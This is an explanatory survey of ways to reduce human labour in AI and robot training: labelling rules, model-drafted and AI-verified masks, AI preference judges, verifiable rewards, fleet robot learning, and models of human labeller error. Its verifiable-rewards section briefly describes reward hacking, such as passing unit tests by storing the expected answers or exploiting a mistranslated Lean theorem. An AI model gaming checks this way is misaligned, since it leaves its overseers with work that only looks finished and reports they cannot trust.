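The supply of people to label, compare and supervise limits how fast human-in-the-loop training can grow, so developers have looked for parts of the work to automate. A model can draft labels for people to check, or make comparisons in their place. A program can test whether an answer is right, and robots can learn from their own successful attempts. These methods save a lot of time, but people usually still do some of the work, such as correcting image masks, writing tests or putting the robot's objects back where they started.

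### Labelling by rule

Snorkel, which Ratner, Bach and colleagues introduced in 2017, was a forerunner of these methods. Experts write short labelling rules instead of labelling examples one by one, and each rule can vote for a label or abstain. For a spam filter, one rule might vote "spam" if a message mentions a lottery, and another might vote "not spam" if the sender is in the user's address book.

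The rules make mistakes and contradict each other, so Snorkel estimates how far to trust each one from how often they agree. In the simplest case, three rules never abstain, make mistakes independently and are each as accurate on spam as on other messages. Let $m_{ij}$ be the share of messages on which rules $i$ and $j$ agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If $a_1$ is the accuracy of the first rule, and all three do better than chance, then

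$$2a_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

Suppose the first and second rules agree on 74 percent of messages, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. The three values of $m$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the right-hand side is 0.8 and the first rule is 90 percent accurate. This calculation needs no labelled messages. As with Cohen's kappa, though, mistakes that two rules share make both look more accurate than they are.

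In Snorkel's user study, experts built models 2.8 times as fast with rules, and predictive performance averaged 45.5 percent higher than after seven hours of hand labelling. But rules suit text better than pictures, because it is hard to write a rule about pixels.

### Models draft and people check

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines objects in pictures. It learns from masks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object. The internet has plenty of text but few masks, so Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, built what they call a data engine, in which the model helps people make its next training data. It had three stages:

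1. **Assisted drawing.** Annotators clicked on points inside and outside an object, SAM drew a mask at once, and they touched it up with a brush and eraser. The team retrained the model six times during this stage. The average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds, and the stage produced 4.3 million masks on 120,000 images.
2. **Filling the gaps.** The model drew the masks it could predict with high confidence, and annotators added the objects it had missed. This produced another 5.9 million masks on 180,000 images.
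3. **Automatic drawing.** The model worked alone on 11 million images. It proposed masks at each point of a 32-by-32 grid and kept those with high confidence that hardly changed when the cut-off for including a pixel moved slightly. After removing duplicates, the team had 1.1 billion masks.

People would have needed about 4.3 million hours to draw 1.1 billion masks at 14 seconds each. A model trained on the 10.2 million masks from the first two stages could make about 100 times as many.

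In the second stage, the average time per new mask went back up to 34 seconds, because the model had already masked the easy objects and only the hard ones remained for people. Time per item is a poor measure of progress once a model's output determines which items people see, since a team could be getting far more data from each hour of work even though every remaining item takes longer.

Later projects report similar speed-ups. For video, *SAM 2* (2024) cut annotation time from 37.8 to 4.5 seconds per frame. In *SurgSLOT* (2025), people labeled a few frames of each surgical video and a model extended those masks to the remaining frames, which raised output from 3 to 26 masks a minute.

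The saving depends on how good the drafts are. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) found that SAM cut annotation time by about 94 percent on one set of images with sharp outlines and strong contrast, but by only 33 percent on chest X-rays.

It also depends on how easily people can check a draft. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) asked people to write examples, each a question paired with a database query. In five minutes they finished 2 examples by hand, 3.75 with a chatbot and 8.75 with a tool built for the task. One participant said that the chatbot supplied plenty of data, but that matching its queries to the database's structure took time.

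### Models check the drafts too

In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) also gave models part of the checking. SAM 3 finds every object in a picture that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". In its data engine, one model suggests phrases for a picture and another draws the masks. The first check is whether the masks are accurate and match the phrase, and the second is whether every matching object has a mask. A person corrects any picture that fails the second check.

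At first, people did all the checking, on 4.3 million picture-phrase pairs. The team then used the resulting accept-or-reject decisions to fine-tune Llama 3.2, one of Meta's language models, to do both checks. With these AI verifiers, the second phase added 122 million pairs, and the third added 19.5 million from harder and more varied sources. The team retrained SAM 3 six times in the second phase and seven times in the third, using each new version to draft the masks for the next round. The resulting dataset has 52 million masks. A separate dataset, which the engine labelled without human involvement, has 1.4 billion.

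To measure the saving, they timed four ways of labelling the same pictures of food and drink. Neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had been trained on this subject. The table shows the human time per pair, in seconds.

| Method | Phrase matches something | Phrase matches nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw all the masks | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| People start from SAM 3's masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
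| People check the masks, then correct failures | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI verifiers check, people correct failures | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Drafts alone saved only 4 seconds. Dividing the work into quick checks and occasional corrections saved another 36, and the AI verifiers saved 27 more. About 58 of these 67 seconds came from phrases that match nothing in the picture, which made up 88.5 percent of the pairs. The data engine is therefore better at quickly confirming that an object is absent than at saving work when there are several objects to outline.

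For video, people took 40 percent longer per phrase when they started from the model's proposals and checked them, but they also found 9 percent more objects.

The AI verifiers were about as accurate as human ones, but SAM 3 combined with the verifiers scored 62.3 on the team's image benchmark, where people scored 72.8. Judging a mask is easier than producing one, for models as well as for people, so the team could give the checking to models first and keep people for the corrections.

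Another experiment tested whether masks filtered by AI verifiers were good enough to train on. The team fine-tuned SAM 3 on food pictures with unchecked masks, with AI-filtered masks, and with masks that people had checked and corrected. Unchecked masks helped only a little. The AI-filtered masks did slightly worse than the human-checked ones at first but caught up as the amount of data grew. They caught up only when the training also included the earlier high-quality data. Without it, the gap was larger, mainly because nobody had added the objects that the model missed.

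### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A simpler way to divide the work is to let a model decide the cases it is sure of and send the rest to a person. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a system for organising data on how batteries age, gives the arithmetic. The system accepts any decision whose confidence is at least a threshold $\tau$. Let $\text{cov}(\tau)$ be the share of decisions it accepts and $\text{risk}(\tau)$ the error rate among them. If people never make mistakes, then

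$$\text{remaining error} = \text{risk}(\tau)\times\text{cov}(\tau), \qquad \text{human effort} \propto 1 - \text{cov}(\tau)$$

Suppose there are 1,000 decisions. With a low threshold, the system might accept 800 with a 2 percent error rate, which leaves 16 errors and sends 200 decisions to people. With a higher threshold, it might accept 600 with a 0.5 percent error rate, which leaves 3 errors and sends 400 decisions to people. The designer can plot the number of errors against the number of human decisions for each threshold, then choose the threshold that meets the error target with the least human work.

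Someone has to check a random sample of the accepted decisions to draw that curve, because otherwise no one would see the model's confident mistakes.

### AI judges for preference comparisons

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparisons that people make in RLHF. It receives a prompt with two responses and written instructions for judging them, and its choices become the training data for a reward model. People only write the instructions. Anthropic used this method in 2022 to train a model to be harmless, and called the instructions a constitution.

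On some tasks, AI feedback works about as well as human feedback. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google trained models to summarise text, using AI feedback (RLAIF) for some and human feedback (RLHF) for others. Human raters compared both with a supervised model, and preferred the RLAIF summaries 71 percent of the time and the RLHF summaries 73 percent of the time.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, say that AI feedback does not always work well because it depends on the wording of the prompt, the difficulty of the task and the judge's own biases. They add that the cases an AI judge gets wrong are often the ones that matter most when a company adapts a model to a specialised task. The company would have little to teach a general-purpose model that already judged every case as the company would.

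One response is to mix human and AI labels. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, collected both for about 10,000 comparisons. They trained many reward models on different mixtures, then trained another model to predict a reward model's performance from its mixture. A router uses these predictions to choose which comparisons people should label. The best mixtures beat both all-human and all-AI labels by 7 to 13 percent on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

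RLTHF, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, finds the AI judge's likely mistakes without needing human labels for every comparison first:

1. A language model labels every pair of responses.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. For each pair, the system calculates the reward of the response that the language model chose minus the reward of the one it rejected.
4. The system keeps the labels with large positive gaps, reverses those with very negative gaps, and sends people the pairs that are negative but less extreme, starting with the most negative.
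5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, and the process repeats from step 3.

The gap can help find wrong labels because a reward model learns patterns that hold across many pairs. If the AI judge usually prefers the more accurate summary but mislabels one pair, the reward model will still tend to score the more accurate summary higher, which contradicts the label. To set the cut-offs, the system sorts all the pairs by gap, which produces a curve that drops steeply from a group of very large gaps and then flattens out. If the curve bends at +2, the system treats a label as probably backwards when the gap is below −2. It reverses the label on a pair with a gap of −2.5 and sends a pair with a gap of −1.5 to a person.

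RLTHF matched the quality of full human labelling on two datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries, using human labels for only 6 to 7 percent of the pairs. Models fine-tuned on its labels did better than models fine-tuned on the fully human-labelled data, possibly because the method removes some careless human labels along with the AI's mistakes.

RLTHF is best at finding mistakes that break a pattern. If the AI judge always picks longer answers and the customer wants short ones, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, and the wrong labels will have large positive gaps. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check a sample of the large-gap pairs, less than 0.1 percent of the data. If people disagree with many of those labels, someone has to rewrite the instructions. A sample that small would catch a judge that is wrong about most things,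 but could easily miss one that is consistently wrong about a rare topic.

### Rewards from automatic checkers

For some tasks a program can check the answer, so training needs no human or AI judge. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

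Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem and 4 are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25, so a right answer scores 0.75 above average and a wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every answer is exactly average and the model learns nothing. The training problems therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

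In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a language model with rewards for correct final answers to mathematics problems and for programs that passed their tests, plus a small reward for following a set format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, without any human examples of how to reason. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for these tasks because it had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in long training runs.

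This kind of reward uses human work very efficiently, because a problem with a known answer can be used to score any number of new attempts by any later version of the model. A preference label, by contrast, compares two particular responses and becomes less useful once training has changed the responses the policy produces.

How much a checker can replace depends on the task:

| Task | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
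|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | Whether the final answer matches | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Computer program | Whether it passes the unit tests | Whether the tests cover what the user wanted, and whether others can maintain the code |
| Formal proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement means what it should |
| Plugging in a cable | Whether the plug makes contact | Whether the robot was too rough |
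| Summary or advice | Length, format and some facts | Whether it is useful and fair |

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones, are the easiest of these to cheat. If a sorting program is tested on only two lists, it can pass by storing both answers instead of sorting. More tests make this harder, but someone has to write them.

A proof checker such as Lean is much stricter, because it verifies every step of a proof by fixed logical rules, but it cannot check whether a person or a model translated the theorem correctly. If the translation includes an assumption that can never be true, Lean will accept a very short proof that does not show that the original theorem is true.

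In summaries, advice and most other writing, the features that automatic checks can measure, such as length and format, matter least. A model trained only on these would learn to write summaries with the right length and format but not necessarily useful content. Developers still need preference judgements for such writing, either from people or from models that people have instructed.

### Robots that learn from their own successes

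Robots can also use success as a training signal, and a fleet of them can gather successes quickly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, tested this with up to 96 two-armed robots. The researchers started from π0, a vision-language-action model, and trained it on five tasks in three steps. The model first copied human demonstrations, then learned from human takeovers across a fleet using HG-DAgger, and finally learned from the robots' own attempts, without further human demonstrations or takeovers.

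The researchers tested each policy 120 times per task on two robots that had not been used to collect the training data. Six people also attempted each task 20 times by remote control. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Demonstrations | Plus fleet corrections | Plus the robots' own runs | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting flowers in a vase | 35.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
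| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 82.5 |
| Handling a phone and its charger | 15.8 | 60.0 | 97.5 | 71.7 |
| Screwing a stool together | 63.3 | 81.7 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Packing a phone in its box | 1.7 | 79.2 | 98.3 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 36.3 | 81.0 | 97.3 | 80.7 |

Human corrections raised the mean success rate by about 45 percentage points, and the robots' own runs added 16 more. The final policies beat the human operators on all five tasks, but this does not show that they would beat people working with their own hands. The operators used remote control, which is awkward, and on three of the tasks an attempt counted as a failure if it stalled for more than eight seconds. The operators' results also varied widely; on the phone-packing task, one succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two others in 19.

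### How copying successes can help

A robot can improve by copying its own successful attempts. Suppose it uses a firm grip half the time and a loose grip the other half. The firm grip works in 90 percent of attempts and the loose grip in 30 percent, so the robot succeeds 60 percent of the time, and 75 percent of its successes use the firm grip. If it copies only its successes, it will use the firm grip 75 percent of the time and succeed 75 percent of the time. Another round raises its success rate to 84 percent. But a robot that rarely succeeds has little to copy. After training on demonstrations alone, the phone-packing policy succeeded in only 2 of 120 tests, so it needed the human corrections before it could learn from its own runs.

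The method, called FERT, also uses failures to decide which successes to copy most often:

1. A robot attempts the task, and a person labels the attempt as a success or a failure. Successful attempts go into a shared store.
2. After a failure, the system takes roughly the last three seconds before the attempt ended and searches the store for the most similar stretches of successful attempts. It compares camera images and joint positions, and allows for differences in speed.
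3. It picks the ten closest matches, adds a second of movement on either side of each, and raises their priority.
4. The policy trains to copy actions from the store, and draws those with higher priority more often.

If a robot drops the lid while closing the phone box, for example, the policy gets extra practice on recordings of other robots closing it properly. It never copies the failed attempt. The priority $w$ of a short sequence of actions changes after each search by

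$$w \leftarrow 0.88\,w + o$$

where $o$ is the fraction of the sequence that lies inside a matched stretch. A sequence that starts at 0.5 rises to 1.44 if the whole of it matches and falls to 0.44 if none of it does, so the policy then trains on the first more than three times as often as on the second.

With these priorities, the full method raised the success rate of 16 robots packing phones from 79.2 to 86.7 percent. When the policy copied all successes equally, the rate fell to 64.2 percent. The paper proves that copying successes equally improves the policy if each update is small enough and the successes come from the current policy. But the real system made many updates from recordings of earlier versions of the policy, so the guarantee no longer held.

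### Larger and smaller fleets

The researchers trained robot fleets of different sizes and kept the collection time per robot the same, so larger fleets also supplied more data. The table gives success rates for packing a phone. Learning from corrections started from the demonstration policy, which succeeded 1.7 percent of the time. Learning from the robots' own runs then started from the corrected policy, which succeeded 79.2 percent of the time.

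| Robots | Learning from corrections | Learning from their own runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | – |
| 4 | 32.5 | 50.8 |
| 8 | 65.0 | 70.8 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 86.7 |
| 32 | – | 92.5 |
| 64 | – | 95.0 |
| 96 | – | 98.3 |

Corrections helped less and less as the fleet grew. Going from 8 to 16 robots added only 2.5 points here, and on the charger task, 8 robots did no better than 4. On the stool, success fell from 80.0 percent with 8 robots to 63.3 percent with 16. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to watch and correct so many robots well, though the data also changed in other ways. They got the best starting policy for these three tasks by combining the corrections from fleets of every size.

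Training on the robots' own runs gave better results as fleets grew, but with small fleets it often made the policy worse. With four robots, the success rate for phone packing fell from 79.2 to 50.8 percent, and with two robots, the rate for the charger task fell from 60.0 to 40.0 percent. A small fleet may not produce successful examples for all the situations in which the policy fails, so the policy practises a narrow set of movements and loses others.

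### The work that people still did

Nobody had to demonstrate or correct anything in the last step, but people labelled every outcome, reset every scene and watched for danger. The 96-robot run lasted a working day and produced 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute outside the lunch break. On average, only 65 robots were moving at any time. Faults took up 1.3 percent of robot time, so most of the idle robots were presumably waiting for someone to put the phone, box and charger back in place.

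The method therefore reduces the need for skilled work more than the need for people to be present. Resetting a scene takes less skill than steering two robot arms, so it is easier to find people to do it, but a fleet twice as large would still need about twice as many resets. An automatic success detector could take over the labeling. The resets are harder to automate because unpacking a phone is another manipulation task.

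The paper also reports that FERT beat RECAP by 11.5 percentage points on average, but this is weak evidence about which method is better. RECAP normally alternates between practice and training several times, and the researchers ran only one round. For phone packing, RECAP trained on 458 new attempts and 978 earlier ones, while the 96-robot FERT run collected almost 10,000. RECAP also used human takeovers, which FERT did not. A fair test would give both methods the same number of robots, hours and rounds.

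### Automating the operator who intervenes

Reinforcement learning on a single robot usually needs an operator who watches and takes over, as in HIL-SERL. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced that operator with a few fixed rules and one recorded demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, works as follows:

- A window slides forward along the demonstrated path as the robot moves. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from every point in the window, the system steers it to the nearest one, unless that would take it backwards.
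- If the robot makes almost no progress for 20 steps while it is close to the object, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions, the system stops intervening.

The last rule matters because the demonstration may be clumsy. In a drawer-opening test without the rule, the policy improved for a while and then got worse, because the system kept pulling it back to the demonstrated path. With the rule, a policy can do better than the demonstration. On one task, the demonstration took 99 steps and the trained policy needed 54.

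AutoSERL succeeded 50 times out of 50 on six tasks, such as inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon. It needed less training time than HIL-SERL on three of them, the same on two and slightly more on one. Training for the spoon task took 35 minutes instead of 70. The version without any interventions failed on four of the tasks in the same training time, even with 20 demonstrations. A person still labelled successes and chose the recovery points. The main tests also started from the same position every time, which makes a single recorded path unusually helpful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one demonstration cannot show how to recover from many kinds of failure.

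In one example from the *UniIntervene++* experiments, a robot closed its gripper without picking up a ring. AutoSERL steered the gripper back to the demonstrated path, and the robot continued the task holding nothing. Across five tasks in these experiments, AutoSERL succeeded 73.7 percent of the time, and a person had to control 14.3 percent of the training steps.

UniIntervene++ has more kinds of help to choose from. At each decision point, a scheduler hands control to the learning policy, to a controller that steers towards a successful demonstration, or to a program that plans the task from the estimated positions of the objects. The program can open the gripper and try the grasp again. The scheduler learns which choice leads to success, and receives a small penalty for using help. At regular intervals, it must also let the policy act without help for a while. Without these tests, the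 scheduler might keep using a reliable form of help after the policy no longer needed it.

| Method | Success rate | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Interventions controlled the robot for 56 percent of UniIntervene++'s training steps, about the same share as people controlled with HIL-SERL, but almost all of UniIntervene++'s interventions were automatic. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent as its success rate rose from 0 to 88 percent.

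The 0.8 percent covers only time at the controls, not the time a person spent watching, ready to take over for safety, mostly early in training. It also excludes the work of preparing the planning program, on which the method depends heavily. On the two tasks where the researchers removed the program, the final policy never succeeded. When they instead removed the demonstration-following controller, it still succeeded about half the time.

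## Human error, fatigue and simulated teachers

People who supply labels, comparisons and corrections make mistakes. An algorithm that treats every answer as correct learns those mistakes, so many methods include a model of how people err. Most experiments also replace the person with a simulated teacher, and the results can be misleading if the simulation models human error poorly.

### Models of a fallible person

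The simplest model gives the person a constant error rate. They know the right answer but give the opposite one, say, 10 percent of the time. The rate is the same for an obvious choice and a near tie, although people are more likely to make mistakes when the options are close.

The Boltzmann model makes errors more common as the options get closer. It is the Bradley-Terry formula with one more number, $\beta$, for how reliably the person follows the scores:

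$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When $\beta$ is 0, the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, they get closer to always choosing the better option. When $\beta$ is 1, they choose the better option 98 percent of the time if the scores differ by 4, but only 52 percent of the time if they differ by 0.1. Errors on close pairs also do less harm, because the two options are almost equally good.

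*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) adds three more habits. A person with a short memory gives more weight to the end of a clip. In the paper's version, each step counts 10 percent less than the one after it, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 percent of the weight. A robot that walks well and then stumbles can therefore lose to one that stumbles and then walks well. A person may also skip a pair if neither clip shows anything worth rewarding, or call a tie if the two are about equally good.

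### What wrong answers cost

Asking several people and taking the majority answer is the obvious way to deal with mistakes. If each person is wrong 10 percent of the time, three people give the right majority 97.2 percent of the time. Five people raise this to

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{5-k} \approx 99.1\%$$

To be 99 percent sure of an answer, a team therefore needs five labels, whereas one from a perfect labeller would be enough. The number of labels needed rises steeply with the labellers' error rate.

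| Wrong answers | Labels needed for a majority that is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 30% | 31 |
| 40% | About 130 |

The team can save much of this labeling by stopping once one answer is two votes ahead. At a 10 percent error rate, that answer will be right 98.8 percent of the time, after an average of 2.4 labels. A reward model can also average out mistakes across similar pairs, so it doesn't need a settled answer for each one. But all of these calculations assume that people err independently, and 130 people may all miss a robot's fall if the clip's camera angle hides it.

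### How real people teach

Real teachers also do things that none of these models include. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could only drag the mouse up to send a positive reward or down to send a negative one, and click on an object to show what the reward was about.

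On average, 69.8 percent of the rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot was doing badly, so Sophie's later improvement does not fully explain the high share. Some said they believed Sophie would learn better from praise. Others may have given up on criticism because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it.

Many participants also used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next, although the instructions described rewards as feedback. Of the 18 participants, 15 praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it, so the praise could only have meant "use this". The algorithm credited the praise to Sophie's last action, so praising the bowl just after Sophie put down the eggs taught the robot to put down eggs.

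One solution is to let people give guidance as well as feedback. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a companion paper with the same main title, changed the robot so that it could use both, and a second group of users taught it significantly better on several measures. People still give feedback on what they assume a robot will do next. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), which classifies the ways people choose to teach robots, therefore has to define evaluative feedback as covering assumed future behaviour as well as past behaviour.

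People's feedback also changes over a session, though not always in the same direction. Thomaz and colleagues expected participants to lose interest, but participants gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they noticed that the rewards worked. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. COACH allows for people praising less as an agent improves, but an algorithm designed for that pattern would misinterpret feedback from people who praise more.

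The timing of takeovers is unreliable too. For *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of failing robots five times each and marked when they would step in. The timing of more than half their interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For the less consistent operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for a robot to drop what it was holding. Zhang and colleagues name fatigue as one cause of inconsistent takeovers, but these measurements can't separate it from slow reactions or a change of mind.

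Some paid workers submit answers generated by a language model. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers on a summarising task had used one. In a follow-up study, the estimate was about 30 percent, and asking workers not to use a model and making copying and pasting harder roughly halved it. Both estimates predate current models, so they are a poor guide to today's rate. Cohen's kappa will not reveal the problem, because two workers who paste answers from the same model will agree.

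### Simulated teachers and B-Pref

For preference comparisons, a simulated teacher normally picks the clip that earns more of the task's true reward, which the learner never sees. Because it answers instantly, researchers can run an experiment ten times instead of once. They can also measure exactly how well the trained agent does, since they know the true reward.

Most published reductions in human input come from experiments with simulated teachers or replayed labels. These include Asghari and colleagues' tenfold cut in comparisons, *CueLearner*'s ratios and most active learning results. According to Lee and colleagues, the preference-learning studies they built on used simulated teachers that never made mistakes.

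B-Pref is their benchmark for testing algorithms on less perfect teachers. Each has a single fault, so that its effect is easy to isolate.

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Noisy | Follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistaken | Gives the opposite answer 10 percent of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |
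| Skipping | Refuses pairs in which neither clip is good enough |
| Tie-calling | Declares a tie when the totals are close |

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE has the agent explore varied behaviour before anyone answers a query, so that the first clips are worth comparing.

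Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-calling teachers, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On the harder walking task, they did better with the skipping and tie-calling teachers than with the perfect one. Forcing a choice between two equally clumsy clips may teach the reward model a difference that hardly matters, which is a good reason to give people a "can't tell" button.

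In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report how far PEBBLE's performance falls and test their own method, RIME, which is meant to find the wrong labels. They measure performance by a score on the walking tasks and by the success rate, in percent, on the button task.

| Task | PEBBLE, no wrong labels | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | PEBBLE, 30% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 877 | 749 | 431 | 741 |
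| Walking on four legs | 620 | – | 125 | 301 |
| Pressing a button | 100 | 93 | 22 | 80 |

The drop at 30 percent is worse than it looks, because those runs had twice as many labels as the runs at 10 percent.

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label is probably wrong if the partly trained reward model gives it a very low probability. RIME trains on labels whose probability is above a moving threshold and ignores most of the rest, but it reverses those with a probability below one in 1,000. Like RLTHF, RIME cannot catch consistent mistakes, because the reward model learns them as patterns.

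Even with this filter, wrong answers use up human time. At a 30 percent error rate, RIME succeeded at pressing the button 39 percent of the time with 10,000 labels and 80 percent with 20,000. Christiano and colleagues' simpler remedy is to assume that some answers are random. This made little difference to PEBBLE in Lee and colleagues' tests with the mistaken teacher, and Cheng and colleagues found the same at a 30 percent error rate.

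### Real people compared with programs

Studies that use both human and simulated teachers find that a program's answers are a poor substitute for a person's. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human comparisons were usually almost as useful as simulated ones, but the contractors had instructions for each task.

Cheng and colleagues had five students with no background in robotics compare clips of a one-legged robot learning to do a backflip. Nearly 40 percent of their answers differed from those of a simulated teacher that used a reward function written by experts, which is four times the error rate of B-Pref's mistaken teacher. Yet RIME learned to do repeated backflips from only 100 of these comparisons.

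If the students had flipped 40 percent of their answers at random, each answer would have carried about 0.03 bits of information, and all 100 together about 3 bits. That seems far too little to teach a backflip, so many of the disagreements with the program were probably not random mistakes. Some may have been close calls, and in others the students may have had a different idea of a good backflip from the people who wrote the reward function.

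Real teachers can also change which algorithm looks best. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that several older methods did better with simulated teachers than with real ones on some easy tasks, such as walking, and warns that tests with simulated teachers can mislead. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one combination of methods did much worse with the simulated teacher than with people, while two others did about the same with both. The size of the error, and even its direction, depends on the algorithm, so researchers can't correct for simulation by lowering every result by a fixed percentage.

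### Takeovers that mislead the learner

Faulty takeovers are harder to simulate, because the person chooses both the moment and the action. One example is a long takeover that ends in success. Luo and colleagues warned HIL-SERL's operators that this makes the earlier mistake look good. Three newer methods are meant to make the algorithm less dependent on good operators.

SiLRI, from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), follows people closely only where they are consistent. When operators hung up a decorative knot, they all picked it up in much the same way, but their movements varied in the parts that needed precision. SiLRI learns the average human action $h(s)$ in each situation $s$ and its spread $\sigma(s)$, then limits how far the policy's action $\pi(s)$ may differ:

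$$\lVert \pi(s) - h(s)\rVert \le \kappa\,\sigma(s)$$

Suppose $\kappa$ is 2 and the spread is 1 millimetre at the grasp and 5 millimetres at the hook. A policy that differs from the human average by 3 millimetres is over the limit at the grasp but well within it at the hook. A separate network sets the penalty for each situation. It raises the penalty at the grasp and lowers it at the hook, where the robot can then look for a better action than the human's.

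SiLRI reached a 90 percent success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL took, and it succeeded every time on long tasks that other reinforcement learning methods struggled with. Like SiLRI, BEE treats consistency as a sign of quality, and it does so for each direction of movement. If an operator always grips a cup too hard, a robot trained with either method will learn to do the same.

Zhang and colleagues' method, GAINS, deals with inconsistent timing in human takeovers. Like RLIF, it gives the robot a penalty just before each takeover. Because operators react at different moments, the same action may be penalized in one attempt but not in the next. An ordinary critic estimates only the average of these outcomes. GAINS estimates their full distribution and, when exploring, picks the action with the best average over its worst 70 percent of outcomes.

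For example, one action might always lead to a total reward of 7.5, while another leads to 10 in eight cases out of ten and −1 in the other two. The second has the higher average, 7.8, but it averages 6.9 over its worst seven cases, so GAINS picks the first. This makes the robot avoid actions that sometimes alarm the operator, but the method doesn't identify which takeovers were justified.

On two real tasks, GAINS passed 90 percent success within 35 to 60 minutes. On a simulated box-pushing task it reached 94 percent, 44 points more than RLIF. In the simulations, people decided when to step in, but trained programs supplied the corrections. These were more reliable than real operators' corrections would have been, which helped a rival method that partly copies corrections. That method learned faster than GAINS on the two easiest tasks.

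Takeovers are especially clumsy on humanoid robots. In *ROVE* (2026), the operator wears motion-capture equipment and must match the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators then tend to hesitate or pull the hands back while adjusting to the robot's position. ROVE therefore splits each takeover into an adaptation stage, which lasts until the operator makes real progress, and a recovery stage.

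The robot loses 1 point at every step and 500 at the end of the adaptation stage. Suppose an operator takes 30 steps to adapt and another 100 to finish the task. The value is then about −630 at the moment of takeover and about −100 at the start of recovery. The successful ending no longer raises the value of the original mistake, and the robot doesn't learn to copy the operator's hesitation.

ROVE also trains its critic to be optimistic by penalising estimates that are too low more than those that are too high. If half of the attempts from some position finish in 100 steps and half take 300, an ordinary estimate would be the average, −200. If the penalty for low estimates is nine times as large, the estimate becomes −120, closer to what a good operator achieves.

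Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, the robot's success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 percent at putting bread in a toaster. On the same robot, HG-DAgger, which copies everything the operator does, including poor corrections, ended up worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

### Helping people teach better

Another approach is to improve the teaching. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) found that a demonstration can complete a task and still be bad training data. In simulation, differences in the path, timing or angle of contact of successful demonstrations lowered the trained robot's success rate by an average of 70 percentage points. They used the results to build augmented-reality guidance that shows people how to give demonstrations robots learn well from.

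In a study with 20 novices, robots that learned from trained people had success rates 63 percentage points higher at moving blocks, and 55 points higher on a longer task, than robots that learned from untrained people. The benefit remained after the guidance ended. The trained people did not record more demonstrations, so for a large project, training people might be a much cheaper way to improve a robot than collecting more data. But the training takes time, and a fair comparison would give the untrained group that time to record more demonstrations.

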